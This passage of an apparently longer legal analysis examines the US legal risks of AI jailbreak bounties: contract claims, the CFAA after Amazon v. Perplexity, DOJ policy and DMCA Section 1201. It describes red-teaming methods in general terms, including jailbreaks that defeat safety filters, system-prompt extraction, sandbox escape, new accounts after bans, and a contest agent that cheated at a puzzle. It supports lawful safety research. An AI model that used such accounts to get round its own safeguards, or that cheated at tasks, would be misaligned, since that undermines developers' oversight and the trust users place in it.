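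CCDH had used two methods. For a February 2023 report, it used a tool to scrape, or automatically collect, posts from ten accounts that Twitter had reinstated. CCDH estimated that those accounts would bring Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. When CCDH's American arm opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms that forbade scraping without Twitter's consent.

CCDH also used data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media posts and had a licence from X. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that subscribed to Brandwatch, had shared its login with CCDH several times since at least early 2021.

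X sued only CCDH's American arm for breach of contract, over the scraping. It also sued CCDH's American and British arms and the foundation over the Brandwatch data, claiming that they had violated the CFAA, interfered with Brandwatch's contract with X, and induced Brandwatch to break that contract.

X also sued unnamed "supporters and funders" of CCDH, alleging that they had directed or taken part in the wrongdoing, and said it would name them once it learned who they were. People who fund a bounty could face a similar claim. A donor who gives general support has done much less to direct the bounty than one who helps choose the targets and set the payments.

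Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 and did not let X amend its complaint, Fortune (2024) reported. He also dismissed the claims against the foundation, according to YubaNet. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he assumed that X's factual allegations were true and considered whether they would support a valid claim.

For the three state-law claims, CCDH relied on California's law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which punish people for speaking on public issues. The defendant first has to show that the claim arises from something it did to further free speech on a public issue. The plaintiff then has to show a reasonable probability of winning. If it can't, the court strikes the claim, and the defendant can normally recover its legal fees. The law does not apply to federal claims such as the one under the CFAA.

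X argued that it was suing over the data collection, not the reports. Breyer rejected this argument, holding that collecting data for a report is newsgathering, which California courts treat as protected activity in its own right. Whether CCDH had collected the data improperly didn't matter at the first step, since X could raise that at the second. He also thought X cared far more about what CCDH had said than about how it got the data.

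The state-law claims all required damage, and X's main losses came from the reports. X said that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications and at least five more had put planned campaigns on hold. It estimated its losses in the tens of millions of dollars. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had said something false. Breyer wrote that X wanted to avoid "the burdens of pleading a defamation claim" while still seeking damages for harm to its reputation. He held that X could not use a contract claim to recover advertising revenue it had lost because of CCDH's speech.

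X also sought to recover the money it had spent on investigating. Breyer wrote that if X had really spent money in response to the scraping, it did so because of the harm to its image, not because scraping had harmed the platform. Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group* quotes part of this passage.

Several civil liberties groups supported CCDH, arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explained when the court dismissed the case. They also argued that a term that stops researchers from scraping should be void because it is against the public interest, according to Gurakar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). An organiser would benefit if a court accepted the second argument and applied it to clauses against jailbreaking. But X's contract claim failed because of damages,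 so the case does not show that a developer's ban on testing is unenforceable.

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (No. 24-2643). In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), the civil liberties groups ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to uphold the dismissal. The judges seemed sceptical of X's case at a hearing that appears to have taken place on 30 September 2026. Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that one judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions do not always predict their decision, however. A news search found no ruling since the hearing, but anyone relying on the case should check the docket.

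### How far the case protects a bounty

The dismissal should reassure an organiser that wants to publish its participants' findings. Whether a popular AI model gives dangerous answers is surely a public issue, and collecting examples for a report looks a lot like newsgathering. A developer that complained of losing customers after an embarrassing report would face the same problem as X.

A more careful developer could avoid some of X's mistakes by leaving the report out of its complaint and asking only for its computing costs, the cost of its staff time and an order to stop the testing. This would not automatically avoid the anti-SLAPP law, because Breyer said that courts should look past the label on a claim. But a judge would find it harder to conclude that the developer was really suing over speech, especially if it sued before the organiser had published anything.

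The developer could also make a better case than the platform did against CCDH that the testing had caused harm. CCDH copied posts that people had already made, whereas a jailbreak can make a model produce new and dangerous material, and other people can reuse the jailbreak. If a developer had to pay engineers to work through a weekend because a bounty had revealed a way to get instructions for a nerve agent, it could plausibly say it was protecting the public rather than its image.

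A claim for inducing breach would be much more straightforward against a bounty organiser than it was against CCDH. X had to argue that CCDH must have known, from its experience with social media data, that Brandwatch's contract with X would forbid this kind of access. X did not accuse CCDH of offering Brandwatch money. The organiser of a jailbreak bounty publicly offers to pay people who have accepted the developer's terms for doing what those terms forbid.

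Some organisers also have a weaker claim to be gathering news. Mozilla, which sells early access to 0DIN's reports, would find it harder than CCDH to argue that it collects findings to inform the public. California's anti-SLAPP law also excludes some commercial speech, so a lawyer for an organiser that sells its findings would need to check whether the exclusion applies.

The organiser may not be able to rely on California law. Other states have weaker anti-SLAPP laws or none, and a developer with a choice of courts may sue in one of those states. X sued Media Matters, another non-profit critic, in a federal court in Texas in November 2023. Breyer's ruling would also not bind other judges, even in his own district. A ruling by the Ninth Circuit would carry more weight, but California's courts would still have final authority over California contract law.

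Developers also have a practical reason not to sue, which may matter more than these legal points. CCDH argued that X had avoided a defamation claim partly because it did not want CCDH to investigate the content on its platform. A developer that sued over a jailbreak might have to hand over internal records showing what it knew about the weakness and when. It might well prefer to close the accounts and fix the model.

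But if a developer does sue, the defence can take years and strain an organiser's finances even if it wins. CCDH won in the district court within eight months, but the appeal was apparently still pending more than three years after X filed the suit. Before launching, a small organisation should find out whether it has insurance or a lawyer who would defend it for free, because it would otherwise have to pay a lawyer before it could recover any fees.

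### When the organiser has its own account

If an organiser checks jailbreaks through its own account, the developer has a simpler claim because it no longer has to prove that the organiser induced anyone else to break the terms. A business account does not avoid this problem. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses also forbade customers from bypassing its safety measures or usage limits.

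Organisations that accept OpenAI's ordinary terms, unlike individuals, must also cover OpenAI's costs, including legal fees, if someone else makes a claim against OpenAI because of how the organisation used the service. For example, if an organiser checks an entry by having an agent send emails, and a stranger who receives one sues OpenAI, the organiser could have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

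The worst arrangement would be for the organiser to open one account for all participants to use so that they would not have to risk their own. Sharing an account breaks OpenAI's terms, and the organiser, as account holder, would be responsible for everything participants did under it. Anthropic similarly forbids users to resell or pass on access to Claude through unauthorised means. It also forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, and a suspicious developer might treat a bounty as such activity even if every participant had a separate account and good intentions.

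Splitting an organisation in two offers limited protection. X brought its contract claim only against the arm of CCDH that had opened the Twitter account, but sued the British arm on the other claims. An organiser that kept its account in a separate company could expect a developer to try something similar.

The organiser would do better to check entries without breaking the terms. If the flaw also affects a model with downloadable weights, the organiser can test it on its own machine, subject to the licence. It can also ask participants for complete logs and a screen recording, although these are easier to fake than a result the organiser has reproduced. Or it can send the entry to the developer and pay only if the developer confirms it. That gives the developer a veto over the prize, so the rules would need to cover what happens if the developer never replies.

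## Computer misuse law in the United States: Amazon v. Perplexity

A participant who breaks a contract can lose an account and some money. If the same testing also counts as unauthorised access to a computer, it may be a crime, and the developer can bring a civil claim even if no one accepted its terms. In the United States, both kinds of liability come mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hacking. Courts have narrowed the Act in recent years. The most useful new ruling for a bounty is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which a federal appeals court considered in August 2026 who is accessing a website when an AI agent browses it.

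### What a developer or prosecutor has to prove

A developer would most likely rely on section 1030(a)(2) of the Act, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Almost every computer on the internet is protected, because the term includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. A model's answer presumably counts as information. The parties to a case about AI testing would therefore argue mostly about access and authorisation.

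Congress defined exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that one is not entitled to obtain or alter. For example, a customer who logs in with their own password and then opens another customer's files exceeds authorised access, while someone who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorisation.

A private plaintiff usually must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Loss can include the cost of responding to the offence, checking for damage and restoring data. Staff time can be enough, but the Supreme Court wrote in 2021 that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. Judge Breyer dismissed X's CFAA claim against CCDH because X had not alleged losses of that kind.

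A developer that spent $50,000 retraining a filter after a jailbreak would say it was repairing its system. The participant would reply that the filter was already weak and that the jailbreak did not change it.

Prosecutors do not need to prove $5,000 of loss. A first offence under this part of the Act is normally a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A participant hoping to win $1,000 is fairly obviously seeking financial gain, so if the access was unauthorised, the prize could make the offence a felony.

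### Three cases on permission

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence plate database for money. He was entitled to use the database, but his department's policy forbade using it for that purpose. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, explains that the Supreme Court ruled he had not exceeded his authorised access because the policy restricted why he could use the database, not whether he could enter it. The Court compared authorisation to a gate, writing that "one either can or cannot access a computer system", and that the same is true of areas within the system. It worried that a broader reading of the law would criminalise breaking everyday computer rules.

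In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, held in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025) that employees who break their employer's computer-use policy do not violate the CFAA if there is no evidence of code-based hacking.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), LinkedIn had sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop copying public profiles. The Ninth Circuit ruled at a preliminary stage that copying pages anyone can see without logging in is probably not access without authorisation, even after such a letter. A chatbot that people can use without an account resembles those public pages, but most bounty testing requires an account.

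*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the most worrying of the three for a bounty. Power ran a website that brought together a person's social networks. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought 100 friends to the site, and it used participants' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to spread the offer. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

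The Ninth Circuit held that Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough until Facebook's letter arrived, but that it then needed Facebook's permission as well. The cost of the time Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding met the $5,000 requirement. The court also held Power's chief executive personally liable because he had directed the campaign. But it said that breaking a website's terms of use does not, on its own, violate the CFAA.

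### What a cease-and-desist letter changes

A developer can send a letter barring someone from its service for almost nothing, and ignoring that letter can turn a contract dispute into a computer crime. A participant who keeps using the service after being personally told to stay off it is in much the same position as Power. Opening a new account after a ban, as Reid Southen did with Midjourney, also looks a lot like switching IP addresses to get around a block.

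If the developer sends a participant a letter telling them to stop jailbreaking but leaves their account open, it is less clear whether they are still authorised. The developer would argue that it had withdrawn part of their permission, while the participant would argue that the letter only repeated the terms of service and that, under *Van Buren*, a person who can still log in is still authorised. The participant's argument seems stronger, but it would be unwise to rely on it and keep testing. An organiser could require participants to report any such letter and refuse to pay for tests they run after receiving it.

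### Does a jailbreak pass a barrier that the CFAA recognises?

Neither *Van Buren* nor the Ninth Circuit cases concerned a jailbreak typed into a participant's own paid account, so either answer has to be inferred from the courts' reasoning.

The participant would first argue that their access was authorized, because they paid for the account, entered their own password and sent text to a service that exists to receive it. The developer's servers then accepted the prompt and ran the model on it. The model also composed the forbidden answer on request rather than retrieving it from a restricted file, so it is awkward to call the answer information in the computer that the participant was not entitled to obtain.

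A bounty participant could argue that the developer has only prohibited a way of prompting the model. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar restriction in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), where a support company had downloaded Oracle's files with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that using a prohibited method does not violate California's computer crime law if the taking itself is generally permitted. The participant could also rely on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

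The developer would reply that its safeguards are technical barriers, which count as gates even on a narrow reading of *Van Buren*. Some developers run a separate filter that blocks dangerous prompts and answers. A participant who is blocked and then disguises the request until it gets through has defeated code that the developer wrote to keep that material from them. *Rimini* would not help a participant who obtained a recipe for a nerve agent, because the developer does not let users obtain one by any method. The developer could add that the model does hold the information, spread across its weights, even though no single file contains it.

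In a case over an ordinary jailbreak, the participant has the better argument. Wu's analysis of the blocks that Amazon used against Perplexity's shopping agent supports this view. Amazon's customers could still log in, and Amazon objected only to the software they were using, so Wu calls the block "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". A safety filter is similar because it rejects one prompt but lets the same customer send another. But Wu is arguing for what courts should do, and the Supreme Court's footnote leaves room for a judge to disagree. A judge who has just seen working instructions for a weapon may also be less willing to read the Act narrowly.

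Some other findings on 0DIN's price list are riskier under the CFAA. A hidden system prompt is stored text that the developer has tried to keep from users, so it fits the words "information in the computer" better than a newly written answer does. Escaping the sandbox where a model runs code, or reading data from a stranger's session, is close to conventional hacking because the participant enters a part of the system that the developer closed to them. A participant who demonstrates the session flaw with two accounts of their own is much safer, because they are entitled to see the data in both.

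A valid account also does not protect a participant who deliberately knocks the service offline. A separate part of the CFAA covers anyone who sends code or commands and intentionally causes damage without authorisation, and making a system unavailable counts as damage.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can carry out tasks such as finding a product on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to the evidence before the appeals court, only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

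Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, and repeated this after the launch. Much of the dispute concerned a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software visiting a website. A string identifying the Assistant would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon alleged that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome instead. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October 2025 and sued in the federal district court in San Francisco four days later, according to a newsletter from the legal services company HaystackID.

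Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending.

#### The injunction of March 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on *Power Ventures*, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) quotes her as finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. Perplexity had its users' permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had withdrawn its permission. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

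Mozilla joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity. Mozilla makes a browser, so it had an interest in the case apart from 0DIN. The Knight First Amendment Institute also supported Perplexity, because journalists and researchers often study platforms with tools that work through accounts that users volunteer. Under Judge Chesney's reasoning, a platform could have stopped such a project by writing to the researchers, even if every volunteer wanted it to continue.

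#### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel unanimously cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person or a company. It reasoned that "[h]owever advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

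That left the user and Perplexity as the parties who might have accessed Amazon's servers. Following *Van Buren*, the panel treated access as entering a computer system or a part of one. It found that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as entering them. The user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

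The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It said the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analysed authorisation. The distinction is fairly thin, because both companies worked through customers' accounts after receiving a letter. It also means a letter can still be effective against a company whose own computers connect to the site.

The rule of lenity supported the panel's conclusion. The judges wrote that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability", since a customer who asked the Assistant to shop might be guilty of aiding Perplexity's unauthorized access. They doubted that Congress had intended this. They reached the same result under California's law, which may define access more broadly, because the question was still who had accessed the computers or caused the access.

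Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. The judges found the alleged damage to customers' shopping experience rather abstract and the evidence of security risks limited. They thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choices and hold back a new technology.

#### The limits the court set

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It confined its decision to the meaning of access under the CFAA and to the evidence about how the Assistant dealt with Amazon. It expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant could amount to entering Amazon's servers. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

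ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges also did not need to decide whether anyone lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court left the panel's ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proves that those servers did communicate directly with Amazon's, the ruling will lose its main factual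 basis. The case may have changed since that report.

### Applying the ruling to three organisers

The Ninth Circuit did not consider a bounty, so everything about the three organisers below is inference from its reasoning.

#### An organiser that only publishes rules and pays

This organiser sends nothing to the developer's servers and is less involved than Perplexity, which wrote the software and whose servers guided the Assistant around Amazon's site. Under the panel's reasoning, only the participants access the model, so a developer would have a weak claim that the organiser itself violated the CFAA.

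A cease-and-desist letter to this organiser would withdraw permission to access the developer's systems, which the organiser was not using. But if the organiser kept the bounty open, the developer could use the letter as evidence that the organiser had knowingly encouraged unauthorised access, much as in a claim for inducing breach of contract. The risk would be greatest if the developer had also banned particular participants and the organiser kept paying them.

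#### An organiser that reproduces submissions on its own account

The ruling does not protect an organiser that accesses the model as a user. Such an organiser has to argue that typing a jailbreak into one's own account is authorised, which is probably right until the developer withdraws its permission. The developer can also send a letter to the organiser more easily than to hundreds of anonymous participants, because the organiser's name and address are usually on the contest page. Once a letter tells it to stop using the service, the organiser should stop checking entries there, even if it disagrees with the developer's reasons.

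Borrowing a participant's login after that would be a mistake. The organiser could argue that the account holder had agreed, but Power was held liable even though its users had agreed.

#### An organiser whose website passes on prompts

In some contests, participants type prompts into a chat box on a web page, and the organiser's server sends them to the developer's API and returns the answers. The organiser's computers therefore communicate directly with the developer's, whereas the panel found that Perplexity's computers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) warns that courts may treat designs like this differently.

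This organiser usually owns the account as well, so it also has a weaker position than Perplexity on authorisation. Participants may never have had any permission from the developer that the organiser could rely on. A court would probably treat the organiser as accessing the developer's servers, perhaps together with whoever typed the prompt. The organiser could still argue that jailbreaking through a valid account is authorised, but it would be defending prompts written by strangers whom it can't easily control.

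Wu would replace the panel's test with one based on whose task the software is carrying out. Under that test, a company whose agent follows a user's directions would normally share the user's permission, wherever its servers are, but would lose that protection once it used the session for its own purposes. This would not help most organisers because, although the participant wants a prize, the organiser built the page to collect jailbreaks for its own research or, in some cases, to sell.

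Ticketmaster won its 2007 case against RMG, a software company, on several legal theories, which shows that a middleman between users and a website can lose in court. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman says the facts of the case remain murky. As he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and passed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG to avoid being blocked. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers of AI agents do for their users, and thinks that at some undefined point the provider will become the legally responsible party.

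An organiser could reduce its own risk by giving participants a script to run on their own computers with their own accounts, which is much closer to how Comet works. But the participants would then be the ones accessing the system, so they would take on most of the CFAA risk, and they probably have less money for lawyers. An organiser that chooses this design to reduce its own risk should tell participants that this is the reason.

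#### Participants who test AI agents

The ruling may also put participants at legal risk. If the user is the one who accesses a website through an agent, a participant who tells an agent to break into a real company's website may have broken in themselves. They could not blame the agent, because the panel treated it as a tool, and they probably could not blame its developer either.

Liability is less clear when an agent attacks a website without being told to, because the CFAA requires intentional access. A participant who had asked only for a restaurant booking would have a good defence, much better than that of someone who had spent a week trying to provoke the agent into attacking something. Participants can avoid most of this risk by testing agents against websites they own or inside a sealed environment, as Palisade did.

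### What the ruling leaves open

The organiser of a bounty might be liable for helping its users, whereas the judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* worried that users might be liable for helping the company. Federal law punishes a person who aids or induces a crime as if they had committed it, and the CFAA has its own conspiracy provision. A public offer of money could be strong evidence of inducement, and an agreement to pay for a specific attack could be evidence of conspiracy.

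But a prosecutor would first need to show that a participant's access was a crime. If typing a jailbreak into one's own account is authorised, paying someone to do it does not make it unauthorised. An organiser that pays only for such jailbreaks therefore faces much less legal risk than one that pays participants to obtain other customers' data.

Civil liability is less clear. The CFAA lets a victim sue "the violator", and courts have disagreed about whether that includes someone who only encouraged or directed the access. A lawyer advising an organiser would have to check how courts have ruled where the lawsuit is likely to be filed.

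A developer can still sue for breach of its terms or for inducing a breach. It might also claim trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, such as a server. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that electronic messages count as this kind of trespass only if they damage the computer system or impair its functioning. A few hundred prompts would not normally do that, but a script that slowed the service for other customers might.

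**Other circuits.** The ruling binds federal district courts within the Ninth Circuit, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it, so an organiser in New York cannot rely on a court there to follow it. *Durenleau* suggests that the Third Circuit would also read the CFAA narrowly, but that case concerned workplace rules, not who accesses a computer through an AI tool.

California's computer crime statute covers a person who accesses a computer or "causes" it to be accessed, and it has no $5,000 minimum for a civil claim. A developer could argue that an organiser who paid for an attack had caused the access. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Perplexity under this statute, but Perplexity had not offered a prize for accessing Amazon's systems. Under *Rimini*, the developer would still have to show more than the use of a forbidden method to obtain information that the person was permitted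 to obtain. Other states have their own statutes, which a lawyer would need to check separately.

### The Justice Department's policy on security research

On 19 May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of the people who use it.

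Being paid does not disqualify a researcher, but looking for flaws to extort the owner does. A participant who threatened to publish a jailbreak unless the developer matched the organiser's prize would therefore probably be disqualified.

The policy was apparently still in place in 2025. The Justice Department can change it without Congress's approval, so a participant who wants to rely on it should read the current version in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors.

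It is unclear how much AI safety testing the policy covers. It mentions "safety" when describing how researchers use their findings, but the testing itself must concern a security flaw or vulnerability. Stealing a system prompt to show that an application leaks data fits that description well. A jailbreak may fit too, since it defeats a protective measure. But someone who shows that a model gives biased advice or flatters its users has probably not found a security flaw, and neither had the Palisade winner whose agent cheated at a puzzle. The kinds of testing that fit the policy worst are mostly also the least likely to involve unauthorised access.

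These participants may benefit more from another part of the same policy, under which prosecutors are not supposed to charge someone under section 1030(a)(2) merely for breaking the terms of service of a website or online service open to the public. This covers a lot of ordinary testing, whether or not it counts as security research. But this protection ends once the owner has clearly revoked permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the person has received and understood. A participant who ignores such a letter would have to rely on the protection for security research.

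The policy only guides federal prosecutors in deciding which cases to bring, so it does not stop a developer from suing. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A participant might gain a judge's sympathy by showing that their work met the department's definition of good faith, but the CFAA has no exception for good-faith research. State prosecutors enforce their own states' computer crime laws and do not have to follow the policy.

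## Prompt attacks as circumvention or trade-secret theft

A developer that cannot prove unauthorised access to its computers may still have two claims under American federal law. Copyright law forbids people to break digital locks, and trade-secret law forbids them to take or spread confidential business information. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, made both claims in 2025 against a rival that it accused of using prompts to extract its hidden instructions. The trade-secret claim is the greater risk for a bounty organiser, because a person can be liable just for buying a stolen secret.

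### What Section 1201 forbids

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to protect films, music and software from piracy. The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to decrypt the work, or otherwise avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if its ordinary operation requires a person to apply information, such as a password, or a process, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

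Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools for circumvention. This ban covers technology, products and services that are designed mainly for circumvention, have little other commercial purpose, or are marketed for that use. An organiser that gave participants a program for breaking a model's encryption could violate the ban even if nobody won a prize.

One of the law's permanent exemptions covers security testing, but only with the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator, so it does not help an independent bounty. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. Petitioners must show that the ban on circumvention is harming, or is likely to harm, lawful uses of a type of work. But the Librarian cannot exempt anyone from the ban on supplying tools, according to the Office's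 *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). An exemption could therefore protect participants but not the organiser that supplied their tools.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted each prompt as a separate act, a participant who sent 1,000 prompts would owe at least $200,000.

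### What prize money does to the criminal test

Violating Section 1201 is a crime if a person does it wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000. The Copyright Act defines financial gain to include expecting to receive anything of value. As under the CFAA, a participant hoping for a prize would probably meet the financial-gain requirement, even if the prize was only free API credits and they never won it. Offering a prize therefore takes away a defence that volunteers who want nothing in return would normally have.

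A prosecutor would still have to prove that the participant circumvented something and did so wilfully, which generally means knowing it was illegal. That would be difficult if the participant had relied on the Copyright Office's published view that jailbreak prompts are not circumvention.

A non-profit organiser may earn nothing from the bounty it funds, but prosecutors could still accuse it of aiding a participant who wanted the prize. An organiser that sells its findings, as Mozilla does, has its own commercial motive.

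### The 2024 request for an AI research exemption

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. Three organisations supported him and wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They were the bug bounty company HackerOne, the policy company OpenPolicy, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. A group of academics including Shayne Longpre, lead author of the safe harbour proposal, also supported the exemption. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of the research.

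No major AI developer opposed the petition in its own name. The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app makers; the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. They called the proposal far too broad and argued that the petitioners had not identified any digital lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the developers' terms of service. The disc licensors also worried that the proposal would cover any disc player that uses AI.

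In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that developers restrict research by controlling their own platforms and closing accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not change. She recommended refusing the exemption, although she considered the research valuable and probably fair use. The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

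#### Accounts, usage limits and safeguards

To reach that result, the Register had to decide whether common methods of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) count as circumvention.

The Register accepted that a login system is a classic access control and that hacking through one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers in the record had used valid logins, sometimes on new accounts they opened after a ban. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person has no right to use it. She followed those courts, adding in a footnote that she was not approving the conduct. Her finding does not affect liability under the CFAA, where opening a new account after a ban is considerably riskier.

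She reached a similar conclusion about rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. These limits only require the user to slow down, not to supply a key, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to space out requests to stay within them.

Her most useful finding for a bounty is that the safeguards jailbreaks defeat don't effectively control access to a work. She considered filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions that guide the model, and training that makes the model refuse. Users don't need to supply any particular information to get past these safeguards, she wrote, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will work. She cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them.

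She added that a jailbreak would probably not be circumvention even if the safeguards did control access. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. A participant who gets a model to answer has defeated the safeguard's purpose, but the safeguard is still running, and nothing in the record showed that a jailbreak disabled or bypassed it as a technical measure.

The Register's main reason would still apply to developers' better filters today, although one could argue that these are much closer to locks than the filters in the 2024 record. A filter that blocks nearly every dangerous request still does not require an ordinary user to supply a key.

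#### The disagreement over hidden instructions

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the Register on exemptions, supported this one. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. NTIA thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt the developer has trained the model not to reveal has circumvented an access control.

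As under the CFAA, a developer has a stronger case over a system prompt than over a newly written answer, because the prompt is existing text, which copyright may protect. The Register said only that jailbreaking "as described in the record" was unlikely to be circumvention, and she did not discuss system prompts at any length. An organiser that pays for extracted system prompts therefore has less reason to rely on her view than one that pays for harmful outputs.

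### Why supporters called the refusal a partial win

HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had reduced the legal risk for independent researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy said AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate" because researchers threatened under Section 1201 could now point to the Office's reasoning. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote that assessment, had some interest in presenting the outcome as a success because he founded the Hacking Policy Council and argued for the exemption at the hearing, but his account of the findings is accurate.

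The Register's findings on Section 1201 protect researchers less than an exemption would have, because an exemption has the force of law. The findings are an official opinion based on limited evidence, which a judge may find persuasive but does not have to follow. Breaking encryption or other copy protection also remains risky, particularly for research into something other than security, such as bias.

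The existing exemption for good-faith security research does not cover most bounties. It applies to programs on devices the researcher lawfully acquired, or on computers whose owner or operator authorised the work. A participant could perhaps use it to study the security of a model running on their own machine, but not one on a developer's servers. The Register declined NTIA's request to read "security flaw or vulnerability" broadly enough to include biased or infringing outputs.

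Courts have since read Section 1201 fairly narrowly in other AI disputes. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that OpenAI had not circumvented an access control by ignoring a website's robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid (Sookman, 2025). In July 2026, another judge dismissed Google's Section 1201 suit against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results, but left Google free to refile (Masnick and Dark Helmet, *dmca 1201*). Neither case involved a jailbreak. The New York ruling gives participants only modest support, because a safety filter, unlike a robots.txt file, blocks some requests.

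#### The proceeding now under way

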